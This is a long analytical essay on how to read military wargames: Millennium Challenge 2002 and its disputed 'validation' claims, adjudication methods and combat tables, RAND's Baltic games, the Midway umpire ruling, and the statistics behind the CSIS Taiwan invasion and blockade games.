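The command acknowledged the sinking. Cash told the Department of Defense briefing that operational net assessment had "obviously" failed. He was watching both sides and had seen the attack coming, as had Bell, but Bell's staff had not. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge 2015) claims that control staff broke a promise to include the lost runs in the analysis. That seems too strong, since Cash discussed the failure in public and the final report describes how Red surprised Blue.

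The command also had good evidence for one concept, and that evidence did not depend on Blue beating Red. In June the Army corps that had trained for 18 months to provide Blue's headquarters left for Afghanistan. Its replacement, III Corps, had less than two weeks to prepare. The command sent it a team of 55 specialists, and Kernan said that they did in days what used to take weeks or months. An outside panel, the Defense Science Board (2003), listed this quickly built headquarters among the strongest results, although there was no corps without the specialists for comparison.

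### "Validated"

None of these arguments justifies officials' later claims that the exercise had validated its concepts. Zenko reports that senior officers at the command and the Pentagon told press conferences that all 11 major concepts had been validated. Anderson and Dilegge remember the command's deputy commander claiming this for three concepts. The magazine SIGNAL repeated the claim, writing that the experiment had "tested and validated" new ways of fighting.

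Van Riper had expected this because it had happened the year before. In Unified Vision 2001, a game in the same programme, he had commanded a landlocked country with 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. Control staff told him that Blue had destroyed all 21. Blue's commander never knew where they were, but the staff had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the game had corroborated effects-based operations. When Van Riper protested, someone promised him that the next year's game would be free and honest. During Millennium Challenge he emailed colleagues because he feared another press release with his name on it. The email reached the *Army Times*, which published his charges on 16 August.

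The assumption about the buried missiles shows how such a claim becomes circular. Designers may reasonably give Blue a sensor that doesn't exist yet so they can study what a commander would do with it. Blue's success then shows what would follow if the sensor worked, but it isn't evidence that the sensor will work or that a concept depending on it is sound.

By September Kernan had narrowed his claim, saying that the command had put forward only two of its four primary concepts. Effects-based operations "ain't ready yet", he told reporters, and the tools for operational net assessment did not exist. The exercise's hypothesis was that a headquarters using both could quickly defeat a determined enemy, so nobody could have validated it while both were unfinished, even if Red had been unconstrained throughout. Myers concedes that the force could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the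 scale desired, but reports that most participants judged the event a success in determining whether it could do so within the decade.

Several successes look weaker in light of Van Riper's report. On 1 August Bell praised a planned special forces raid as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the control group had directly supplied the intelligence for the raid, and its staff later reworked the records to connect the raid with the assessment's database. In September Cash seems to have described the same raid to reporters as an example of the assessment persuading a commander to use a small force instead of a large one.

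The Air Force made a similar claim. Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led the air component, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* that stealth aircraft could "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. Blue may have destroyed some of those defences fairly, but readers can't judge the claim without knowing how many batteries Blue struck after control staff had ordered them to switch on their radars and let themselves be hit.

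Even results unrelated to Red depended on special conditions. Kernan and Cash were enthusiastic about the software that let commanders and staffs at many sites share information. But the command had supplied everyone with the same hardware and software, so it never had to connect the services' own incompatible systems. Cash admitted that the tools worked only in his laboratory and would "melt" outside it.

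The Defense Science Board reviewed the results in the winter of 2002–03. It relied on short presentations and did not assess the design or conduct of the exercise. Its members were not convinced that Millennium Challenge had revealed much new about effects-based operations, and they struggled to understand what operational net assessment was. They complained that the command had not separated what happened from interpretations, judgements and opinions. They also could not tell how far the exercise had included threats meant to keep American forces out of a region. Red's opening attack was such a threat, so the briefers had evidently not made the most famous event of the exercise clear to the board.

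The evidence supported more modest conclusions. A headquarters reinforced by 55 specialists worked well at short notice, but its new intelligence method gave the staff no warning of a surprise attack. After 29 July, nobody tested rapid decisive operations against an enemy free to choose how to fight back.

### The fleet that sank in ten minutes

Critics of the exercise have often concluded that a cheap, low-tech enemy could destroy an American fleet in minutes. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the enemy defeated the battle group in ten minutes with attacks from commercial ships and "other unconventional means". These critics treat the outcome as a forecast, and the outcome itself has serious faults.

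The simulated ships were where the Navy said it would never have put them. Real ships were taking part in the landings and had to keep to peacetime sea lanes close to the American coast. The computer system moved the simulated ships to match, which left them in plain view of the simulated shore instead of over the horizon. Kernan said nobody noticed the positions until just before Red attacked. Staff had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence weapons because they kept firing at airliners and merchant ships.

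According to Van Riper's report, analysts discovered after the attack that the linked models had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The retired naval officer then removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which took only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, off his list of losses. This was a useful check, but it didn't correct for the fleet's position close to shore or the failure of its defences against missiles fired from land and sea. To find out how much the faults mattered, the command would have had to repeat the attack with the ships over the horizon and their defences working.

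A U.S. Naval Institute columnist wrote soon afterwards that the short distances in the Straits of Hormuz suited a surprise attack, but that hitting all the major ships at once would still have taken considerable coordination. If only one had been hit first, the others might have defended themselves. The columnist also suspected that Red's success owed more to Van Riper's skill than to any deep failure of the concepts, though a single run cannot show which mattered more.

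The speedboats have probably also received too much credit. Retellings emphasize them, but Van Riper's own report lists small boats among the Red assets that "had minimal effects".

Discarding the attack because of the modelling faults would also be a mistake. Red's rehearsal flight was visible to Blue, and a Blue intelligence summary of 15 July had noted training for near-simultaneous strikes from several directions on a valuable American target. The staff still missed the attack. They would have known the same things that morning if the ships had been further out, although a different number would have sunk.

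### Doctrine and Iraq

Some products of the exercise spread quickly. By September, General Tommy Franks, who led Central Command, was having its system for planning in flight installed in his aircraft. Joint Forces Command recommended the standing headquarters for adoption. In the winter of 2002–03, Myers wrote that it was time to apply ideas from the experiments to doctrine, including rapid decisive operations and effects-based operations. In January 2004, U.S. Joint Forces Command (2004) announced that its experiments had "already improved joint warfighting". Bell drew a different lesson from losing his fleet and later set up at least 20 red teams in Europe and Korea.

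Officers adopted tools and promoted concepts after the exercise, but this doesn't show that the claim of validation led them to do so. The Pentagon's leaders had favoured these ideas for years and might have pursued them whatever happened in the game.

The link to Iraq is weaker still. Zenko reports that most participants thought the exercise resembled "Running Start", a plan for invading Iraq that Central Command was refining that summer. But Cash said that his staff had changed the scenario after 11 September 2001 to reflect problems Central Command was facing. The exercise may therefore have resembled the plan because its designers borrowed from the planners. Zenko cites no order, memo or planner's testimony showing that a result from Millennium Challenge altered the invasion plan, and settling the question would require evidence of that kind.

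The exercise only partly supports the claim, made by others, that it foreshadowed the difficulties of the Iraq war. It did give good reason not to assume that better technology would reveal what an enemy was about to do. But Red's most famous success was a mass attack on the fleet, which Iraq never attempted in 2003, and most of the play did not cover the occupation that caused the United States so much trouble.

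### Six rules

Anderson served on Van Riper's team, and Dilegge belonged to another red team that supported the exercise. From the case they draw six rules:

1. Never combine a seminar game, an experiment and a live exercise.
2. Never let the people whose concept is under test run the game.
3. Never let them analyse it either.
4. Never claim that a single wargame has validated anything.
5. Make a major game part of a programme lasting at least a year.
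6. Beware of contractors who work for the concept's developers, and of people who use the game to promote pet projects.

They say the command broke all six, but that is not quite right for the fifth. Millennium Challenge followed 23 workshops and 16 smaller experiments over about two years, and it had a rehearsal with Van Riper as Red. Their real complaint is that the command ignored what the rehearsal revealed, and a longer programme would not have fixed that.

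The command had no control over the first rule, because Congress had required live forces, but it could have kept two sets of results instead. One would have recorded what the models and players produced until control staff intervened. The other would have covered the training that followed, with every scripted event marked so that analysts would not count it as evidence for a concept. Van Riper's report lends some support to this separation, since he warned that assessments based on the models' results would differ from those based on the control group's rulings.

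The second and third rules would have helped most here. If outsiders had held the records, Cash's directorate could not have decided alone which of its own ideas had passed. Anderson and Dilegge, two well-placed critics, claim that independent analysts had earlier recommended scrapping the three main concepts and that the command then replaced those analysts with its own. They offer no document to support this.

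Their fourth rule is right about single games, but they also say that nobody should speak of validation until the war is won. Victory is a poor test because a side can win despite a bad concept. Sea trials can also validate a model for a stated use long before any war.

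## Checking how the outcome was produced: assumptions, rules and umpires

Van Riper's report shows which rulings changed the result of Millennium Challenge. Few games have such a detailed witness account, so a reader usually has to work back from the outcome using a methods appendix, a list of forces and whatever the designers are willing to explain.

Six things can decide who wins: the forces each side starts with, the moves it may make, the conditions for victory, the combat tables, the umpires' rulings and the players' choices. Analytical games exist mainly to study the players' choices, so a reader should check whether the other five already determined the result. The simplest check is to change one of those five, leave the rest alone and see whether the same side still wins.

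### A battle that turns on one number

Suppose the invaders have landed on the island, and 12 of their companies attack a port that 8 companies defend. The designers use a rule named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Every turn, each invading company destroys 0.1 of a defending company, and each defending company destroys 0.2 of an invading company because the defenders are dug in. A side withdraws once it falls below half its starting strength.

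The invader attacks head-on every turn and the defender stays in the trenches. On the first turn the invader loses 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 companies and the defender loses 12 × 0.1 = 1.2. After five turns the defender withdraws and the invader takes the port. Suppose the designers raise the defenders' value from 0.2 to 0.25 and both players give the same orders.

| After turn | Invader (0.20) | Defender (0.20) | Invader (0.25) | Defender (0.25) |
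|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 5.6, withdraws | 4.3 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 3.4, withdraws | | |

The invader did the same thing in both battles, so an analyst would be wrong to praise its persistence after seeing only the first or to blame a reckless frontal attack after seeing only the second.

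The victory conditions matter just as much. With the value back at 0.20, the defender wins if the game ends after the fourth turn and the rules award victory to whoever holds the port. Victory conditions also affect how people play, and how AI models play when given stated objectives in a crisis game.

If the field data allow any value between 0.20 and 0.25, the game can't show who would hold the port. It also gives little evidence that each side would lose roughly half its force. That happens in both versions, but largely because the designers also chose the rule that a side withdraws at half strength.

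### Rigid, free and computer adjudication

In rigid adjudication, umpires settle every clash by fixed rules. *Professional Wargaming* (Curry, 2020), a review of military games from the 1890s onwards, reports that the early Prussian games worked this way. Umpires told players only what their troops could see, and looked up the results of clashes in detailed books based on recent battles. Fixed rules have the great advantage that anyone who has them can repeat the calculation. However, readers may mistake agreement between runs for evidence that the rules are right.

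Free adjudication relies on expert judgement. The Prussian officer Verdy du Vernois introduced it around 1870. He dropped many of the formal rules and relied on umpires who had recently been in combat. This made his games faster and let umpires handle moves that no rule covered. But an umpire's opinions can become facts in the game. Curry warns of umpires who use a game to present their own ideas, and the control group that refloated ships in 2002 showed how much power a free ruling can have. Readers should ask for the reasons behind important rulings. Designers can also have two umpires judge the same move separately and report how far they disagree.

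In computer adjudication, a model calculates the results. It can track thousands of units and repeat a battle overnight, but players and readers often can't see its assumptions and may mistake detail for accuracy. Curry examined a military training simulator that represents every soldier and vehicle, in units from a platoon of 30 to a brigade of 3,000. All of them respond to an order at the same moment, so a large unit can attack as quickly as a small one, which a real one can't. In another simulator, players storm a building and reorganise within moments because they are sitting together in a classroom. Real soldiers would be shaken, with their ears ringing. These are one researcher's observations, but anyone could check them by timing the simulated actions.

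Many games combine these methods, and practical limits affect the mix. Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022) describes a game about Ukraine whose designers lengthened each turn from one day to three months to fit a year of fighting into the time available. The longer turns meant they had to adjudicate more abstractly. A reader can learn something from such a game about the course of a campaign but should not expect it to show how a particular battle would go.

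### What declassified games got wrong

Changing one value by a quarter changed the result of the invented battle. The values in real games have differed by far more. Curry compared four sets of army rules, published between 1976 and 1980, that all cover a Soviet T-62 tank firing at a stationary British Chieftain from 750 metres. The British rules give a 96 per cent chance of destroying the Chieftain with a single shot, while the American game *Firefight* gives a 69 per cent chance in a 40-second turn.

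The clearest comparison is between two games with 30-second turns. The Canadian *Contact!* gives 50 per cent and the American *Dunn Kempf* gives 6 per cent, even though the Canadians developed their game from the American one. Curry doesn't compare these figures with combat records, so he can't say which is closest to the truth. He cites historical research that found shooting was ten times worse in battle than in realistic exercises, and ten times worse in those exercises than on a firing range. Designers who correctly copy their values from a firing range may therefore still be badly wrong.

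Some errors in the rules came from ignoring experience. Under the British War Office rules of 1896, umpires were not to consider a frontal cavalry charge against artillery "impracticable", four decades after the Charge of the Light Brigade. The US Naval War College's 1936 rules left out Japan's long-range torpedo because the Americans did not know about it. In the college's rules and scenarios, the expected battle was also a decisive daytime one between big ships, with aircraft in a minor role. This makes it hard to take literally Admiral Nimitz's claim that only the kamikaze attacks had surprised the navy. But rules also have to cover unlikely battles, and Curry notes that it would be unfair to judge the college by its rules without considering the games people actually played.

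Curry argues that Cold War games left out a shortage of Soviet trucks. By 1980 a tank division on the attack needed 1,073 tons of supplies a day and had 1,500 vehicles to carry them, up from only 250 before 1973. He calculates that an invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days if NATO had fought back, and he found no sign of this in the games he could check. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because he seems to apply the 1980 supply figure to an earlier army, and most of the large-scale games from that period are lost, still classified or otherwise unavailable.

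Judging a game by events so far is also risky. Curry calls a 2003 board game about Ukraine "completely wrong" about the scale of the war, because it had Russia and NATO each deploying perhaps 150,000 troops. That criticism was fair when applied to the events of 2014. In 2022, though, Russia did invade with well over 100,000 troops, while NATO sent weapons but no troops.

Curry still thinks professional games are valuable, mainly for training people to make decisions. His best example, which is also a good model of adjudication, is the work of Captain Gilbert Roberts and his staff in Britain. From 1942, they re-enacted recent U-boat attacks on a floor, using the accounts of the escort ships. They worked out where the submarines must have been, devised a better response and taught it to escort commanders. They then used what happened at sea to correct the next games. Few designers get evidence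 of their mistakes so often, and designers studying a war that hasn't happened have no such evidence to use.

### RAND's Baltic games

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, gamed a war of that kind between summer 2014 and spring 2015, with Russia invading the Baltic states with little warning. Shlapak and Johnson published the results in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* in February 2016. Players moved battalions and air squadrons across a map divided into hexagons 10 kilometres wide. The designers rated each ground unit by adding up scores for its weapons, down to the light machine guns, and adjusting for training and supply. The combat tables drew on Lanchester's rule and on separate modelling. The Dupuy Institute's *Are They Channeling Trevor Dupuy?* (2016) asked which scoring system lay behind the ratings. Shlapak and Johnson had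 promised to publish full documentation in a later report.

NATO had about a week's warning, enough to fly in light infantry but not heavy armour, and it began the war with no main battle tanks in the field. Shlapak and Johnson put the Russian force at about 27 battalions in one passage and 25 in another, and elsewhere compare 22 Russian battalions with 12 from NATO. Across the games, Russian troops reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both between 36 and 60 hours after fighting began.

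Shlapak and Johnson trace this outcome to four causes. NATO's ground force was smaller and much lighter than Russia's, and Russia had ten artillery battalions while NATO had no independent artillery. NATO's infantry moved too slowly to retreat, so Russian players could pin it down and go around it. NATO's aircraft did serious damage but had too little time to stop the advance.

Readers can check part of this without trusting the combat tables. Tallinn is about 200 kilometres from the border by road, so an army that arrives in 60 hours has averaged little more than three kilometres an hour. Counting the week of warning, NATO had nine and a half days. Armoured brigades from the United States needed several weeks at best, so they would have arrived too late even if the Russian advance had taken twice as long.

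Readers can weigh the assumptions more easily once they know which side each one helped. Keeping the Polish army at home hurt NATO, and Shlapak and Johnson say they chose it as a limiting case. Letting NATO aircraft use bases in Sweden, which was not yet a member, helped NATO, so that assumption can't explain why NATO lost.

Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military then at CNA, criticized the games that May in *Fixing NATO Deterrence in the East* (Kofman 2016). He found it illogical for Russia to conquer whole countries just to demonstrate NATO's weakness, since it could test the alliance with less effort by seizing a small patch of border. He expected Russia to bring a force several times larger than the one in the games. He also thought it would do better to advance through Belarus to Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and cut off NATO's troops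 instead of racing for the capitals. He thought RAND had solved the problem on its map by filling NATO's empty hexagons with troops, but his main argument was that such a war might well turn nuclear, which would make the number of brigades irrelevant.

A month later, Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues (2016) replied for RAND in *In Defense of a Wargame*, correcting several of Kofman's errors. He had written that the games left out the Baltic Sea, but all of them included it. He had also misread NATO's week of warning as a ten-day limit on Russia's preparations. Red teams had free play, and several did use something like the Belarus route alongside attacks further north. Experts in air, land and naval operations adjudicated every game with the help of the tables. RAND had begun the work to settle an internal debate, and military sponsors joined later.

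The dispute over the size of Russia's army affects two findings differently. A larger army would make NATO's defeat with its existing forces even more likely, but it would weaken the recommendation of about seven brigades, three of them heavy, to prevent a quick defeat. Mueller and colleagues answer that they tested those brigades against a Russian force 60 to 80 per cent larger than the original. That is a good answer, though the tested force was still smaller than the "several times larger" one Kofman had in mind. They concede that the public report left out this test, so he could not have known about it.

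His nuclear objection is harder to answer. Shlapak and Johnson acknowledge that none of the games included nuclear use, although they explored limits that cautious political leaders might impose. The games therefore can't show how a war would end once NATO had prevented a quick defeat.

The Baltic wargames support the finding that NATO lacked heavy forces that could reach the Baltic states in time. They give weaker support to the figure of seven brigades, which depends much more on the combat tables. They don't support a forecast that Russia would invade, because the designers wrote the invasion into the scenario. Mueller and colleagues say they considered an attack plausible but not probable. Kofman's question of why Russia had not invaded in all those years would be a good reply to a forecast, but it doesn't challenge the finding about heavy forces.

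RAND's own wording made its findings easier to misread. Shlapak and Johnson wrote that they had examined the "probable outcome" of a "near-term" invasion and called the findings "unambiguous". De Luce's article in *Foreign Policy* was headlined *If Russia Started a War in the Baltics, NATO Would Lose — Quickly*, though it did quote the qualification that this applied to NATO "as currently postured". Six years later, 19FortyFive's *We're Focused on Ukraine But Look Out For the Russian Threat* (2022) said that the Estonians and Latvians themselves would need the seven brigades that RAND had asked NATO to provide.

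The war in Ukraine later cast doubt on some of the games' assumptions. In mid-2022, RAND researchers who had all worked on wargames involving Russia compared those games with the invasion. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reports that Russian troops were worse equipped and trained than expected. Supply problems began so early that the group questioned whether Russia could have sustained a rapid advance on the Baltic capitals. The 2014 unit ratings may therefore have been too generous to Russia. But the comparison is limited because Russia expected Ukraine to collapse and did not prepare for determined resistance, whereas the games assumed it would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO. Russia's failures in Ukraine also did not change NATO's shortage of heavy forces.

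In other games the outcome hardly depends on combat values. *Wargaming Russian Invasion in the Baltics*, a second-hand account on the blog The Glittering Eye, describes a game in which 16 former officials, lawmakers and security experts played out the Russian seizure of a Lithuanian town. The American side declined to invoke NATO's mutual defence clause, Germany hesitated and Poland kept its troops at home. Better tank data would have changed little in that game, so a critic should ask whether other players, given the same roles and briefings, would have made the same choices.

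### The carriers at Midway

An umpire's ruling is hard to trace if nobody writes it down. The usual example is the Japanese game before the Battle of Midway, in which the umpires revived a sunken carrier. Rubel defends that ruling, but most retellings treat the game as rigged. According to a 2002 column from the U.S. Naval Institute, several carriers were sunk and the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending their superiors. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* reports that the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, and that the umpire ruled it "impossible".

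The evidence for the reversed losses is much weaker than these accounts suggest. According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), it comes from one witness, the naval pilot Fuchida Mitsuo, who published his account in 1951. No records of the game survive. In his version, officers played for four days in May 1942 aboard the battleship *Yamato*, with Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome as chief umpire. Bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and the dice roll produced nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced them to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* was still counted as sunk, but it reappeared in a later game about operations against New Caledonia and Fiji.

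Fuchida is a poor witness to rely on alone. He wrote that Japanese aircraft at Midway were minutes from taking off when American dive bombers struck, but official records showed that they were still in their hangars. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully dispute his story in *Shattered Sword* (2005), which a HistoryNet review says utterly refutes the conclusions of earlier accounts, Fuchida's above all. But they don't defend the game, which the museum quotes them calling "four days of scripted silliness", so it would be wrong to conclude from their criticism of Fuchida that they cleared Ugaki too.

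The ruling may have been sensible. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway attacked the carriers from high altitude and hit nothing, so three hits were closer to the truth than nine. But Ugaki could not have known this in May, so it doesn't show that his reasons were good. Restoring the *Kaga* may also have had an innocent purpose. According to a reader's comment on *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on the amateur history blog Naval Wargames, the historian Alan Zimm argued that the later game would have been pointless without the carrier.

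The same blog rejects a claim by Matthew Caffrey, a professor of wargaming, that Ugaki never addressed what would happen if the Americans struck first, the question he should have asked after losing his carriers. According to the blog, the carrier commander was ordered, because of the games, to keep half his torpedo bombers armed to attack ships. If so, the planners took the warning more seriously than Rubel suggests, but not seriously enough to search more widely.

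Fuchida's more serious charge is that Ugaki frequently set aside rulings so that every operation would go smoothly. If he did, the game was a poor test of the plan, whether or not the ruling on the bombers was correct. A log of Ugaki's rulings would show whether he ever overturned a lucky roll for Japan. Without one, historians can say only that a witness described an umpire who favoured the plan. That account doesn't show that the game predicted the defeat, because bombers from the island sank the carriers in the game, while dive bombers from American ships sank those in the battle.

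### Questions for any adjudicated result

A reader can put these questions to the designers, or look for the answers in their report:

- What forces did each side start with, and where did the numbers come from?
- Which reasonable moves did the rules forbid, and which side did that help?
- What counted as winning, and would one more turn have changed the winner?
- Which values in the tables or the model mattered most, and how far can they move before the other side wins?
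- Who could overrule the dice, the tables or the computer? Is there a record of each ruling, including those that helped the sponsor's side?
- Which decision by a player changed the outcome, and did other players in the same position make it too?
- Did the person describing the game see it happen, and can anyone else confirm the account?

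## Working out how much a set of games supports, and wording the finding

When several teams play the same game and get the same result, the result is less likely to be due to one team's luck or habits. Designers usually report such a series as a tally of wins and losses, which careless readers treat as a probability because it looks like one.

### Eight losses in ten

Suppose the ministry plays its island game ten times. Blue, the defender, loses if the invader holds the port on day ten, when the relief force is due. The ministry wants to know how well the plan works without the radio relay that its red team found vulnerable, so every game begins with the invader destroying the relay. Blue loses eight of the ten games.

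If the games were independent, like tosses of a weighted coin, Blue would have some long-run rate of losing under this design, and the ten games would be a small sample from it. The exact 95 per cent interval, which is the range of rates that fit the sample reasonably well, runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. If the true rate were 44 per cent, only 2.5 per cent of such sets would contain eight or more losses. If it were 97 per cent, eight or fewer losses would be equally rare. The interval includes an even contest, since a fair coin gives eight or more heads in about one in 18 sets of ten tosses.

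The games probably weren't independent. Suppose five teams each played twice. A cautious commander is likely to be cautious both times, so a team's second game partly repeats the first. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of games:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of games, m is the number each team played, and r is the correlation between a team's games. An r of 0 means that a team's first result does not help predict its second, and an r of 1 means that the two always match. If r is 0.5, the ten games count as 10 / 1.5, or about 6.7. The same calculation with 6.7 games gives a wider interval, roughly 35 to 99 per cent.

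The 0.5 is a guess, because five teams are too few to estimate r well. If four teams lost both their games and the fifth won both, a sceptic could reasonably set r at 1 and count only five games, one for each team.

The formula also does not account for learning. Heginbotham and colleagues point out that players who return for a second game have experience from the first, which may affect the outcome. If teams improve, Blue's chance of losing differs between first and second games, so the analyst should report their results separately.

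### A narrow interval

If the ministry ran 1,000 independent games and Blue lost 800, the interval would shrink to between 77 and 82 per cent. The ministry would know very accurately how often Blue loses this game, but little more about the chance of losing the island in a war.

The interval measures only the variation between runs of one design. In the earlier island simulation, halving the missiles' hit rate changed withdrawal from nearly certain to rare. Running both versions 10,000 times would produce two very narrow intervals, far apart, but more runs wouldn't show which hit rate was right.

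To draw conclusions about a real war from the game, the ministry would also need information that the tally doesn't contain: how likely the invader is to attack, to choose a landing over a blockade, and to destroy the relay on the first night, and how real commanders compare with the players.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

The games that CSIS published in January 2023 are a good test of how to read a series because the designers explained most of their choices. The Smith Richardson Foundation funded the project through a grant, as Heginbotham and colleagues disclose. The games were set in 2026, and teams played military commanders who made no political or nuclear decisions. Fixed rules determined the results of combat.

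The designers identified 25 uncertain assumptions, which would give about 33.5 million combinations even if each could take only two values. They played 24 games. Three used the base scenario, which gave every assumption its most likely value, and the others changed one or more assumptions to favour one side. For scenarios with several runs, the losses below are averages.

| Scenario | Runs | Result | US aircraft lost | US ships lost | Chinese ships lost |
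|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | Two clear Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning against China | 270 | 17 | 138 |
| Pessimistic | 18 or 19 | From clear Chinese defeat to stalemate leaning towards China | 484 | 14 | 113 |
| Optimistic | 1 or 2 | Clear Chinese defeat | 200 | 8 | 129 |
| Taiwan fights alone | 1 | Chinese victory in ten weeks | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Japan stays neutral | 1 | Chinese victory | No total given | 62 | About two-thirds of the landing fleet |

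Two rows have uncertain counts because the report's text and appendix disagree. Only the appendix's counts, which include 18 pessimistic runs and one optimistic run, add up to 24. The text also gives a specific result for only 15 of the 18 pessimistic runs. An exact success rate is therefore hard to calculate.

China's win rate would mean little anyway. China won two of the 24 games, or 8 per cent, but in one of them the designers had kept the United States out of the war. They created the other scenario, "Ragnarok", because China kept failing and they wanted to find out what it would need to win. If they had played that scenario ten more times, China's share of victories would probably have risen steeply without any change in the real military balance.

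The designers also kept adding games. Military Times' *In think tank’s Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* describes a week of play in August 2022, when the plan was to analyse 22 games. Adding games in response to earlier results is a sensible way to explore a problem, but it means the 24 aren't a random sample. Heginbotham and colleagues say their method isn't predictive. They still go too far when they claim that such a series gives insight into the "distribution of outcomes for a future conflict", because they chose how often each kind of scenario appeared.

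Playing many games did keep them from drawing a badly wrong conclusion from one player's strategy. In one game the China player tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the whole invasion fleet in a single turn. If that had been the only game, it would have made an invasion look hopeless from the start. Other China players did much better with other strategies.

### Which assumptions mattered

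The assumption that the designers tested most was that a long-range American missile built for land targets could also hit ships to some extent. The United States would have about 3,650 of these missiles in 2026, but only about 450 of the version designed to sink ships. The base scenario included this assumption, but public evidence on it was unclear, so every pessimistic game assumed that the land-attack missile could not hit ships.

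Three of the pessimistic games for which the report gives results changed only this assumption. China was clearly defeated in one of them, and the other two ended in stalemates leaning against it. In the base games, it was clearly defeated in two of three. A difference of one game could easily come from the players. In every base game, the United States fired its entire stock of the anti-ship version within a week. This is better evidence that the assumption matters, because readers can compare that stock with the number of Chinese ships without relying on who won.

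Changing an assumption can have a surprising effect. The base scenario gave ships on both sides good missile defences, and only 7.4 per cent of supersonic missiles got through. In past attacks on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27 per cent. The designers therefore tried a version in which a quarter of all missiles hit. This made American ships more vulnerable too, but it helped the defence of Taiwan because China had many more ships within range.

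### Taiwan holds, and at what cost

Heginbotham and colleagues judged each game by whether Taiwan remained autonomous. They left American losses and damage to Taiwan's economy out of the score and discussed them separately. China won if its troops outnumbered Taiwan's on the island, with enough ports and airfields to bring in more. It lost if most of its landing fleet was gone and its troops held only a small area. Anything in between was a stalemate, which the staff judged to be leaning toward one side or neither.

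This separation lets a reader accept that Taiwan held in the base games without calling the result a success. The United States lost two aircraft carriers in every one of those games, Japan lost an average of 112 aircraft and 26 ships, and Taiwan was left without electricity or basic services. The report, whose last chapter is called "Victory Is Not Everything", takes no position on whether the United States should accept such losses.

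The finding "Taiwan holds" also needs to include the period the games covered. Most covered about three weeks, although the designers thought a full campaign would usually take months. In the stalemates leaning towards China, Chinese troops controlled, or would soon control, much of the southern third of the island. Counting those games as Taiwanese survival would be misleading, because the result still depended on whether China could repair the captured ports faster than the United States could bomb them.

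The main finding is well worded because it includes its conditions. China is unlikely to succeed if Taiwan resists, the United States joins within days at full strength, American forces can fight from bases in Japan, and they have enough long-range anti-ship missiles. The games can't show how likely those conditions are. The first three depend heavily on decisions politicians would make during a crisis.

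Elsewhere the wording is less careful. Heginbotham and colleagues write that in three weeks "the United States will suffer about half as many casualties" as in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. Task & Purpose called the comparison a "prediction", which misdescribes the method, but "will suffer" makes the mistake understandable. "In these games, the United States suffered" would have been safer. The EurAsian Times article *10,000 PLA Troops Killed, 150 Fighter Jets Shot Down* added a second error by putting "US Predicts" in its headline, which presented a think tank's games as a government forecast. Heginbotham and colleagues warn that modelling an invasion doesn't make one "inevitable or even probable".

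### The blockade games

The invasion games left out a blockade, which China might prefer because it carries less military risk. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports on 26 games about a blockade in 2028. China's options ranged from coastguards boarding merchant ships to attacks on Taiwanese, Japanese and American targets, according to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025). Taiwan could stay passive or try to break the blockade by force.

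Energy was Taiwan's weakest point. Isegoria's *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity* (2025) quotes the report's warning that electricity production might fall to 20 per cent of its earlier level, a point at which all manufacturing would stop. Readers can check Taiwan's dependence on imported fuel against trade figures, regardless of who won the games. The 20 per cent figure needs more support because it depends on how much fuel Taiwan has stored, how many ships get through and whether China also attacks the grid.

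The summary published with CSIS's *Lights Out?* concludes that a blockade would not be a cheap or low-risk option for Beijing, since the pressure to escalate would be hard to contain and could lead to a large war. "Could" is the right word, because the games can show how a blockade might lead to a larger war, but not how often China and the United States would escalate that far.

Pooling the invasion and blockade games would give an impressive total of 50, but we couldn't use the pooled results to estimate Taiwan's chance of survival, because nobody knows how likely China is to invade, blockade or do neither.

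### The games the United States is said to lose

Many people have heard that the United States loses its own secret games about Taiwan. The Washington Times (2023) reported that, according to analysts and game organisers, China often won. Heginbotham and colleagues collected several such statements. David Ochmanek, a RAND analyst, said in 2019 that when the United States fights Russia and China in games, it "gets its ass handed to it". Air Force Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote said in 2021 that the trend was "not just that we were losing, but we were losing faster". General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an American concept had "failed miserably" in a game. But another report described a secret game in which the United States could prevail at the risk of nuclear escalation.

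These statements show that experienced officials were worried, but they rarely give the details needed to judge the games, such as the year of the war, the forces, the number of runs or the meaning of "lose". A concept may fail, or an air force may lose most of its aircraft, even in a game where Taiwan survives. Some Pentagon games are set 20 years ahead, to help decide what to buy. Heginbotham and colleagues also think many of the reported results look self-serving, because they support programmes that the agency running the game already favoured.

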